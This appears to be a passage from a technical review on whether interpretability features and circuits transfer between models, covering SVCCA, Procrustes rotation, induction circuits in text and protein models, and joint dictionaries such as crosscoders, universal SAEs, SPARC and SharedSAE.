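*Singular value canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) compares two tables, one for each model, in which matching rows hold the directions of paired latents. It first reduces each table to its main axes of variation. It then finds a weighted sum of A's axes and a weighted sum of B's axes that rise and fall together from row to row, repeats this for further pairs of sums, and averages their correlations. Because the weights can stretch a table as well as rotate it, two tables can score high even when they differ in both ways.

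*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) checks whether the distances between all pairs of latents in A have a similar order to the distances between the matching pairs in B. If the latents for Monday and Tuesday are close together in A and far from the latent for anger, the same should hold in B.

The best match between the two sizes of Gemma 2 was layer 11 of the smaller model with layer 21 of the larger one. Its SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. Its RSA score was only 0.195, but random pairings scored 0.0004. Most other pairs of layers also scored higher than random pairings, except those involving the first layer, and middle layers were the most alike. The Llama pair, compared at one late layer, reached 0.3 on SVCCA.

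The gap between 0.70 and 0.195 matters for transferring labels. It suggests that the paired latents align along some broad axes, but that the distances between individual latents match only weakly. Similar firing patterns don't guarantee a similar arrangement either. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with an average correlation of 0.6 may have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

The researchers also compared groups of latents that each covered one subject, including some subjects an auditor would care about. In the two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions scored 0.83 on SVCCA, against 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairings between models. In Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, emotions scored 0.60 against 0.12, and people and their roles scored 0.66 against 0.15. Countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Language models from one family seem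 to arrange some concepts about people in similar ways.

But the filters had already selected latents that look alike. The comparison with random pairings shows that the choice of partners matters among the remaining latents, but it doesn't cover the 70 to 90% of pairs that Lan and colleagues dropped. Some of those latents may be unique to one model, while others may lack a match only because the other SAE happened not to find them. The researchers also used only 22,500 tokens of text for the Gemma dictionaries, which had 16,384 latents, so a rare latent might fire only a few times. They tried other texts and token counts and found no drastic change.

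### Rotating one model onto another

SVCCA and RSA can show that two arrangements are similar, but they don't give the auditor a way to use A's dictionary on B. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained an SAE on one of nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ in seed and applied it directly to the activations of the others. This mostly failed: average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third of the six layers onward.

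McCann's explanation is that the copies represent the same things in rotated coordinates. Suppose that model A has two neurons, one for French and one for dogs. Three inputs give these activations:

| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| English text about a dog | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| French text about a dog | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |

Model B has the same information as model A, rotated a quarter turn clockwise. A's SAE has two latents, one for each axis, and sets negative values to zero. On B's activations, neither latent is active for the French text, and the French latent is active for both texts about dogs. The SAE's explained variance on B is −1.4, although the two models differ only by a rotation.

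To undo the rotation, the auditor looks for the matrix R that brings B's activations as close as possible to A's on shared inputs:

minimise Σ ‖R h_B − h_A‖², where RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I means R may rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, so distances stay the same. Finding the best R under this condition is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The auditor adds up the products h_A h_Bᵀ over all inputs, writes the sum as USVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and takes R = UVᵀ. In the example, R turns (x, y) into (−y, x), so it sends (0, −2) back to (2, 0), and A's SAE then works perfectly on B.

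On the nine Pythia models, this rotation raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann also tested it on a two-layer transformer that checks whether brackets match, where it raised scores for transfer between seeds from negative to 0.965 or higher. An SAE from an early checkpoint of Pythia scored −0.86 on the finished model without rotation and 0.73 with it, though he tested only one layer in one training run.

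*Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers that differ in seed. Each classifier represents a picture with 512 numbers. The correlation between the same-numbered dimensions of two classifiers averaged 0.005 before a Procrustes rotation and 0.902 after. This is good evidence that the classifiers represent pictures in much the same way, because it compares them picture by picture. The result doesn't show that the coordinates are randomly rotated, since reordering the neurons would also make the first correlation low, and Procrustes would correct that too.

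### Is it really the same features, randomly rotated?

McCann's high reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they look. He also gave the bracket model's SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, so each neuron varied as much as before and the same neurons varied together. The SAE's explained variance on this noise was 0.94 to 0.98, even though the noise contains no brackets or features. The rotated activations of the other seeds scored barely better in the same comparison, at 0.976 to 0.990.

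A rotation that only lined up the main axes of variation in two models would therefore probably score well, even if the models had quite different features. McCann uses the noise result only to show how badly unrotated transfer fails, not as a baseline for the rotated scores, and he reports no such baseline for Pythia. In his forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he says his account would be false if rotation failed to improve transfer between two very large models. That test is too easy, because matching the covariance alone would probably pass it.

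Firing patterns are a better test, since noise would be unlikely to activate the right latents on the right tokens. McCann applied the same SAE to two Pythia models and correlated each latent's activations across them. Rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer, to between 0.25 and 0.44, so the models do have something in common beyond their covariance. But even a correlation of 0.44 means that a latent's activations in one model account for only about 19% of the variation in its activations in the other. Between 15 and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5. McCann describes the unexplained variation as a small residual, which seems to understate it considerably.

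Another difficulty is that the decoders matched without any rotation. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model, and the best match for a latent had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 at the middle layers. This should be practically impossible if one model's directions were a random rotation of the other's. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is usually around 0.04 in size, and the highest of several thousand such cosines would typically be below 0.2.

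McCann calls this a puzzle and answers that the decoders match while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. In an SAE, however, the encoder and decoder work in the same space. If a model's activations are rotated, the decoder must produce rotated activations, so its directions must rotate too. The later experiments show that rotation repairs the reconstruction, but they don't explain why the decoders matched. The paper's list of limitations mentions neither this problem nor the noise baseline.

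The SAE decoders may look alike because the SAEs started from the same random weights and didn't move far from them. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection, shared their initial weights, and they warned that this had probably affected an earlier matching study. McCann's paper doesn't give the seeds used to initialize his SAEs, but it says he trained and evaluated the Pythia SAEs on 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for theirs. With as little training as McCann's SAEs had, two decoders could look alike whatever the models had learned. Retraining the SAEs from different seeds would test this and take little compute.

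The claim that the rotation is *uniformly* random also needs qualification. McCann measured how far R is from the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place, and got 31.99 on average, almost exactly the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation. But for any orthogonal matrix in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 × (sum of R's diagonal entries)

so the result shows only that the diagonal entries add up to nearly zero. A reshuffling of neurons that leaves none in place gives exactly 32. McCann did check for this, and the nearest reshuffling was only about 7% closer to R than the identity was, as one would expect for a random matrix. He also found that R's eigenvalues were distributed like those of random rotations.

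A more direct test found a small departure from randomness. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual neurons between Pythia-160M and other models by their responses to 627 sentences. They then randomly rotated one model's activations and matched them again, which should make no difference if the original axes are arbitrary. The average correlation on held-out sentences fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in all 12 pairs of models. Two Pythia-160M models that differed only in seed scored 0.30 before rotation and showed a similar drop. Individual neurons therefore carry a little information about which axes correspond, but so little that an auditor would still need an activation map.

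Even a good rotation wouldn't show that the features have the same causal role. In the bracket model, McCann measured the damage from removing each component in one seed and tried to use it to predict the damage in another. After he aligned the weights as well as he could, the correlation was only 0.52 to 0.69. For Pythia, he recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them to another seed, but he only tested moving them without rotation.

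If the activations of models trained from different seeds can be aligned, it may be better to train a single SAE on all of them than a separate one for each. Váradi and Kmetty (2026) did this with copies of BERT that differ in seed, using rotation to align the activations. A joint SAE gives every copy the same list of latents, so there are no separate dictionaries to match afterwards, and differences between SAEs are not mistaken for differences between the models.

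## Comparing models that differ in data, objective or architecture

A protein model differs from a language model in its training data, usually in its training objective and sometimes in its architecture. The ESM protein models, for example, learn to fill in masked amino acids, while most language models learn to predict the next token. Researchers have mostly studied these differences in language models, where they can change one and hold others fixed.

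### Different training data

Goldfish is a suite of GPT-style models for 350 languages. The models have the same architecture and training budget, but each learned from text in only one language. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposed using them to test whether models that share no data or vocabulary still learn the same features.

Since the models can't read the same text, Zhou and Salhan planned to give them translations of the same sentences. They would train an SAE on every layer of each model and record how strongly each latent fires on each sentence. They would then correlate latents across two languages and pair them with the Hungarian algorithm. The alignment score would be the average correlation of the pairs.

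The paper is a three-page plan without results, so it doesn't show which latents the models share. Zhou and Salhan expected to find latents for punctuation, numerals and structural delimiters in every language, but these would be of little use to an auditor. Their baselines also need work. The Hungarian algorithm finds the same pairs in any order, so shuffling the latents before matching would change nothing. A proper chance level would come from shuffling the sentences in one language.

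The design is still useful because it needs only pairs of inputs that mean the same thing. An auditor could try it with proteins and their written descriptions, though a description leaves out much more than a translation does.

### Different objectives

A diffusion language model starts from corrupted text and restores all positions together over many steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) trained SAEs on four such models. MDLM and SEDD have the same architecture, training data and size (124 million parameters) but different losses. Dream and LLaDA have the same type of loss as MDLM but different architectures, and are about 60 times larger.

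| Pair | Type of loss | Architecture | Mean cosine similarity | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM and SEDD | different | same | 0.08 | not stated |
| MDLM and Dream | same | different | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| MDLM and LLaDA | same | different | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training objective matters more than the architecture. That conclusion seems too strong. They don't report a chance level or a score for two copies of MDLM that differ only in seed. Changing the seed alone can give a model different axes, so a cosine of 0.08 might have little to do with the loss. Only one pair has the same architecture and different losses. Dream also began as a next-token model, so it was trained on two objectives.

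Their measurements within each model are more informative because they don't require aligning two activation spaces. The researchers compared how strongly latents fired on contrasting texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. In the layer they examined, SEDD spread sentiment over 2.6 times as many latents as MDLM did, and formality over 2.2 times as many. One latent in MDLM could therefore correspond to several in SEDD. However, the comparison again covers only one pair of models, and changing the seed might produce some of this difference.

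The models also differed in when a feature appeared. In MDLM's deepest layer, latents for a text's topic reached half their eventual change within the first 2% of the steps, while in Dream they didn't begin to appear until the last quarter. An auditor who carried over a topic label from one model to another would also need to find out when the feature is active in the new model.

### Different architectures

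In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) did include the comparisons between seeds. They matched latents in Pythia-160M, a transformer, with latents in Mamba-130M. A transformer has attention heads, which move information directly from one token's position to another. Mamba has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. Both models learned from the same text, split into the same tokens.

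The researchers ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia latent, found the highest activation correlation with any latent in any layer of Mamba. They repeated this with a second training run of Pythia and with a second set of SAEs for the same Pythia model.

| What Pythia's latents were matched with | Average best correlation, small models | Average best correlation, 2.8-billion-parameter models |
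|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same model | 0.806 | 0.878 |
| SAEs on another training run of Pythia | 0.725 | 0.847 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 | 0.792 |

For the small models, a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity would average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Using another training run lowered the average by 0.08, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.04. For more than 60% of Pythia's latents, the match with Mamba was within 0.05 of the match with the other Pythia. The true effect of changing architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for each match.

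This is good evidence that architecture has little effect on which latents appear when the data stay the same, though this may not hold for every architecture. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with RWKV, a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent network, the average was 0.61 for Pythia's latents and 0.49 for RWKV's.

The latents that matched best were also the simplest. Those with correlations near 1 mostly fired on a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. Latents that GPT-4o rated as more complex matched less well, even between two Pythia models. Two latents can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers their correlation, so the researchers could not identify any latent as unique to one architecture. An auditor would have the same problem with a protein model, because a low correlation might mean that the reference model lacks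 the feature, or only that the feature is complex.

### One method, different parts

Circuits might recur even where individual latents don't match. The evidence for universality in *Zoom In* came mainly from the early layers of image models, where separately trained networks had similar features, such as curve detectors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more careful claim that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. A text model and a protein model don't meet that condition.

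In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested the claim on small networks in *A Toy Model of Universality*. The networks learned to combine the elements of a group, which is a set of operations such as the rotations of a shape or the reorderings of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks did this with representations. A representation ρ turns each element a into a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying matrices gives the same result as combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The network then scores each candidate answer c by

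trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

which is highest when c = ab. A group has several representations, and networks with different seeds used different ones. Chughtai and colleagues called this weak universality. Strong universality would require every seed to use the same representations.

Addition on a seven-hour clock is a simple example. A network can place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/7, where k is a whole number from 1 to 6. It adds the angles for a and b, and its score for the answer c is cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). Suppose that one seed uses k = 1 and another uses k = 3. For 5 + 4, which is 2 on this clock, their scores are:

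| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Seed with k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Both networks output 2 and use the same method. But over the seven possible values of a, the first network's feature cos(2πa/7) has zero correlation with the second network's cos(6πa/7). Adding the sine features doesn't help, so the best linear map from one network's circle activations to the other's predicts nothing. An auditor who understood the first network would know what kind of method to look for in the second, but couldn't transfer any labels or steering vectors. Real networks use several representations, so two networks trained from different seeds may share some of them.

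Later work has questioned whether even the method is shared. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered networks trained on the reorderings of five and six objects, and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm based on subgroups.

### The copying circuit in text models

The best-known circuit in language models uses an induction head to copy earlier text. If a text contains "Ada Park" and later "Ada", the model predicts "Park". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines an induction head as an attention head that, in a sequence A B … A, attends from the second A to the earlier B and makes B a more likely next token.

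An induction head can't do this alone, because nothing in the token B shows that it came after A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two heads solve the problem in a small transformer. At the position of B, an earlier head attends to the previous token and adds information about A. At the second A, the induction head finds the position that carries this information and copies B.

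This circuit has a measurable effect in much larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) disabled all the induction heads in three language models while the models predicted patterns in made-up sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

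Even language models don't have a single copying circuit to match. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes many induction heads that form in parallel, so weaker ones make up for the loss of the strongest. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compares two situations in which a language model repeats itself. Two heads contributed in both, but the others differed.

Mamba also copies, although it has no attention heads. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how. They ran the model on the sequence A B … A and on a version with another token in place of B. They then moved activations from the second run into the first along one path and measured how far the score for B fell. Replacing the running state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, much more than replacing it in any other layer. A short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before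 it, had combined A and B and written the result into that state.

Mamba did so one token late. Replacing what entered layer 17's state at the position just after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points, while replacing what entered at B itself had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it forms. They conclude that Mamba and the transformer use the same algorithm, which seems fair as a description of the steps. But an auditor who knew only the transformer's circuit would expect to intervene at B, and doing so in layer 17's state would have little effect.

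### Repeats in proteins and DNA

Copying is useful to protein models because many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, often with a few differences that evolved later. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) masked one amino acid in one copy and had ESM-3 and ESM-C predict it. Both models were right at least 99% of the time when the copies were identical and about 79% of the time when they differed.

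To find the circuit, the researchers replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They then estimated how much each component's response to this change affected the prediction. In ESM-3, about 17% of the attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between attention layers) were enough to keep 85% of the performance on inexact repeats. This circuit also worked on exact repeats, but circuits found on exact repeats didn't fully work on inexact ones.

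Pomerants and colleagues grouped the 149 consistently important ESM-3 heads by what they attend to. Ninety-nine attend to positions at a fixed distance and 43 to particular amino acids. The remaining seven are induction heads, which attend from the masked position to the matching position in the other copy. The induction heads were the first components to raise the probability of the right answer.

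| Step | Text transformer | Mamba | ESM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather context | A head adds information about the previous token | A convolution mixes neighbouring tokens | Heads attend at fixed distances in both directions, and neurons respond to similar amino acids |
| Find the answer | An induction head attends to the token after the earlier match | The model reads its running state | An induction head attends to the matching position in the other copy |
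| Place the answer comes from | The earlier B | The state written one token after B | The matching amino acid |

The protein circuit is therefore similar to the text circuit in outline, and the copying step works in nearly the same way, but the matching step differs. A text model can look up the current token, whereas a masked amino acid's identity is hidden, so the protein model has to line up the copies by their surroundings. It also has to match copies that differ by substitutions. Many of its important neurons respond to groups of amino acids that evolution tends to exchange for one another, and those groups would not help a text model predict text.

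Some neurons in ESM-3 fire more strongly inside repeats, as some neurons in language models do. Such neurons help to produce repetition in language models, but in ESM-3 they often lowered the score of the correct amino acid. An auditor could therefore use a label like "repetition" that fits the activity of both sets of neurons on every input, and still wrongly predict the effect of intervening on them.

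Of the two protein models' circuits, only ESM-3's includes neurons for amino acids that break up helices, a common spiral shape in proteins. Pomerants and colleagues suggest this is because ESM-3 also trained on protein structure and function. Both are transformers, and the researchers identified the models' induction heads by attention patterns and causal importance, but didn't compare the computation inside those heads with a language model's.

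For DNA, there is evidence about behaviour but not about circuits. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested whether Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA, can infer a rule from examples. Each prompt paired eight-bit strings with the results of applying a hidden rule, such as flipping every bit. The researchers wrote the bits as randomly chosen DNA letters for Evo2 and as random digits for Qwen3, a family of language models. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40% of the time and the largest Qwen3 model nearly 35%. Accuracy in both families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples.

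When the rule was to copy the string, the largest Evo2 model succeeded in five of eight trials and the largest Qwen3 model in one. Qwen3 copies easily when the examples are laid out in a familiar way, so this result doesn't mean that Evo2 is better at copying. Breslow and colleagues left the mechanism to future work, and no one appears to have traced a copying circuit in a DNA model since. Evo2 combines convolutions with attention, so its circuit might be more like Mamba's than a transformer's.

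### Circuits that depend on biology

Other circuits in protein models have no obvious counterpart in text. *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) examines how ESM-2 predicts which amino acids touch when a protein folds. The researchers chose two proteins for which revealing a few more amino acids makes the model's accuracy jump suddenly. In one of them, a bacterial enzyme called MetXA, revealing two more amino acids raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58.

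The researchers then replaced the activations of SAE latents with their values from before the jump, to see which ones the prediction needed. About 2,400 combinations of a latent and a position, or 0.022% of the total, were enough to keep 70% of the score for MetXA. Latents in an early layer respond to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two places further on, and feed later latents that respond to whole domains, the large, recurring units that proteins are built from. When Nainani and colleagues reset an early latent and passed on only its effect on a later one, the contact score often changed, so the later latents depend on the earlier ones. Across a much larger set of proteins, 17 of the 23 domain labels they tested scored above 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

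These accurate labels were still an uncertain guide to what the latents do. In one layer, removing latents labelled for domains that MetXA isn't known to contain did about four times as much damage as removing the latent for a domain it does have. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model compares related folds. In one layer for the other protein, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct was enough for a score of 0.59, when the target was 0.60, so an auditor who looked only at that layer's latents would have missed almost everything the prediction needed. Methods that follow latents across layers may help. *ProtoMech* describes one that recovers 82 to 89% of ESM-2's performance at classifying protein families and predicting function.

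Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a much simpler prediction in *Retrieval and competition*. Cells begin nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, though they often remove it later. When the first amino acid is masked, the smallest ESM-2 model, with 8 million parameters, usually predicts methionine. It did so for most of a set of 500 proteins that start with a different amino acid, and even for random strings of amino acids.

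The prediction comes mainly from one attention head in the last layer. Earlier heads detect that the masked position is the first one. The last-layer head then attends to the token that marks the start of every sequence and retrieves a methionine signal from it. Other circuits respond to the rest of the sequence and can outweigh this signal. For example, when the masked position came before a run of alanines, alanine became the top prediction once the run reached nine or ten. When Jedryszek and Crook removed the competing circuits, the model predicted methionine at 41% of the positions they tested inside proteins, up from none.

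This circuit supplies a default for the first position, regardless of the protein. A label such as "recognises the start of a protein" would also fit its behaviour on nearly every natural sequence, so an auditor would see the difference only on inputs where the default is wrong.

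## Dictionaries trained jointly on several models

A dictionary trained on several models needs only one set of labels, because each latent is the same entry for every model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the latents of separately trained dictionaries match. Even for two SAEs trained from different seeds on the same language model, Qwen3, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the other SAE was only 0.77. For SAEs trained on different models, it was 0.45.

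Joint training removes this source of mismatch, but its objective can make models look more different, or more alike, than they are.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a joint dictionary for several layers or several models. For models A and B, a crosscoder reads both activations on the same input and computes one list of strengths:

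f = ReLU(U_A h_A + U_B h_B + b)

Each model has its own decoder:

ĥ_A = D_A f + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B

Latent i therefore has one strength, fᵢ, and two directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B. Training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

where the last term is the sparsity penalty. If only model A uses a latent, the crosscoder can save on the penalty by shrinking bᵢ to zero. The lengths of the two directions are therefore supposed to show which latents the models share. The crosscoder assumes that a shared latent has the same firing pattern in both models, because it computes only one strength. It leaves the directions free to differ.

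Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Each shared latent has a direction in both models, and the two directions were almost always closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents their correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, though they didn't investigate. If they are right, an auditor who carried over a label for one of these latents from one model to the other would correctly describe when it fires but might be wrong about what it does.

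They also trained a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size and looked at which layers shared latents. The early layers of all three models grouped together, and so did the late layers. The middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate group from those of the two larger models, which suggests that larger models develop new features in their middle layers. The analysis was preliminary, and they had not yet looked at what the features were.

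### False differences

Most of the latents specific to one version of Claude were hard to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that many latents that appear specific to one model may not be. They identified two ways the sparsity penalty produces false differences between models.

One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty on a latent's direction lengths reduces one of them to zero. Suppose that a latent fires at strength 1, and that its direction should have length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, training sets the chat length to 0.75, the value of d that minimises (1 − d)² + 0.5d. It sets the base length to 0, which minimises (0.2 − d)² + 0.5d over non-negative lengths. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has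 the same feature at a fifth of the strength.

The other is latent decoupling, in which two latents, each exclusive to one model, take the place of one shared latent. A shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2λ to the loss when it fires at strength 1. Two exclusive latents, one for each model, add the same total, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with a cosine similarity of 1 between a latent exclusive to the base model and one exclusive to the chat model.

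To detect both problems, they took each latent that seemed exclusive to the chat model and found the multiples of it that best fitted the base model's activations and the chat model's activations. They then divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The latent in the shrinkage example would have a ratio of 0.2. They also computed such ratios separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed, where decoupling shows up, and for the part it missed, where shrinkage shows up.

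Minder and colleagues ran this test on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 latents that looked exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active across a batch of inputs instead of penalizing length, so splitting a shared latent in two takes up two places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed.

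The better latents also had more effect on behaviour. The researchers added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model. The top half of these closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the same ranking did not identify the latents with the most effect.

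Some of the BatchTopK latents would be useful to an auditor, such as those that respond to false statements by the user, to questions about the model's own emotions, and to different reasons for refusing a request. But over whole responses, the activity the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour as its latents did. This unreconstructed activity therefore matters even when the two models are nearly identical.

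Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. An auditor looking for what is unique to a protein model would therefore be searching among the latents that are hardest to label.

### The universal SAE

A crosscoder needs activations from every model to compute its latents, so an auditor can't use it on one model alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model an encoder of its own. Each training step works as follows:

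1. Pick one model, i, at random.
2. Encode its activations on a batch of images: z = TopK(U_i(h_i − b_i)).
3. Decode z with every model's decoder, and add up the errors: Σ ‖h_j − D_j z‖ over all models j.
4. Update the encoder and decoder of model i.

A universal SAE has to reconstruct every model's activations from any one model's code, so the encoders learn to use the same latent for the same thing. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one with 6,144 latents on three image models: DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; SigLIP, which learns to match images with text; and a ViT trained to classify pictures. Codes from each model explained some of the variance in the other models' activations.

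The researchers then asked whether the latents that the models share are also the important ones. They measured a latent's importance by its contribution to the reconstruction, defined as the squared length of its average activation times its direction. They measured its universality by how many times it fired in all three models on the same part of an image. The two measures had a correlation of 0.63, or 0.89 among latents that fired this way more than 1,000 times.

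This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a latent that fires often scores higher on both measures. It has a higher average activation and more chances to fire in all three models at once. The measure of importance also concerns reconstruction, not the models' decisions. Thasarathan and colleagues point out that universal training selects for concepts that all the models represent well, since those reduce the total error most.

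The dictionary also contains latents that fire almost only for DINOv2, so joint training doesn't hide every difference between models. Many of these latents concern geometry, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point, the tilt of a scene, and the top faces of boxes. This makes sense because DINOv2 is trained to produce consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared their universal SAE with SAEs trained separately on each model. For each model, between 23% and 38% of its directions in the universal SAE had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a latent from its separate SAE. They concluded that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. However, two ordinary SAEs for the same model can also disagree on most of their latents, so the low overlap may not be due to universal training. The comparison included a baseline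 of random vectors but not a separate SAE trained with a second seed.

### SPARC

The universal SAE encourages its encoders to agree but doesn't force them to. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, made agreement a rule. In SPARC, each model's encoder scores every latent, and the scores are summed across models. The k latents with the highest totals are the only ones that any model may use, though each model keeps its own strengths for them. The loss is

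Σ error(h_s, D_s z_s) + λ Σ error(h_t, D_t z_s)

where the first sum covers every model s and the second covers every pair of different models. The second sum is the cross-reconstruction loss, which penalises a code from one model if it can't reconstruct the activations of another.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on DINO, which learned from images alone, and on the image and text halves of CLIP, which learned from captioned images. For each latent, they took the 50 images that activated it most strongly in each model and scored how closely the images' labels matched. A score of 1 means the labels occurred equally often in both sets.

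| How latents are selected | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Together (SPARC) | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| By each model alone | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 | |

Most of the agreement comes from selecting latents jointly. Joint selection gives a score of 0.73 even without the cross-reconstruction loss, because a latent can fire in one model only on pictures where it could also fire in the others. The score of 0.80 is therefore poor evidence that the same latents would fire if they were selected separately for each model.

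SPARC shows that words can help locate things in a model that learned from images alone. The researchers gave CLIP's text encoder the name of an object, such as "cat", and used the resulting latents to locate the object in DINO's representation of a picture. The average overlap with the object's true outline was 0.143, nearly as high as the 0.157 for CLIP's own image encoder, which was trained with captions. Both scores are low. Of these results, this is the closest to what an auditor of a protein model would want to do, but it required a large set of pictures paired with text.

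### SharedSAE

Language models from different families split text into different tokens, which makes it harder to pair their activations. One may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken extended crosscoders from comparing a model with its fine-tuned version to comparing models from different families. Their alignment procedure runs the same text through both tokenizers. When the tokens don't match, it extends the shorter stretch of text until the two match. It can then pair the activations at the ends of the two stretches.

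Ognev and colleagues extended this procedure to four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents on about 4 million aligned positions, with 128 latents active at each. The typical size of an activation differed between these models by a factor of about a thousand. If the researchers simply added up the encoders' outputs, as SPARC does, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total and largely determined the selection. SharedSAE therefore divides each model's list of strengths by its length before adding:

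selected latents = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖)

where a_m lists the strengths that model m's encoder gives to all the latents.

Suppose that two models read the token "1989", the dictionary has three latents, and k is 2. With these invented strengths, model A's list has length 5 and model B's has length 300:

| Latent | A | A ÷ 5 | B | B ÷ 300 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3 | 0.60 | 200 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
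| Number | 4 | 0.80 | 100 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Quotation | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The rule selects "year" and "number". Adding the raw strengths would have given 203, 104 and 200, so "quotation" would have replaced "number" because of its high strength in B. The division affects only the selection, so the codes keep the raw strengths of the selected features. A's code is (3, 4, 0) and B's is (200, 100, 0), and each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activation from that model's code.

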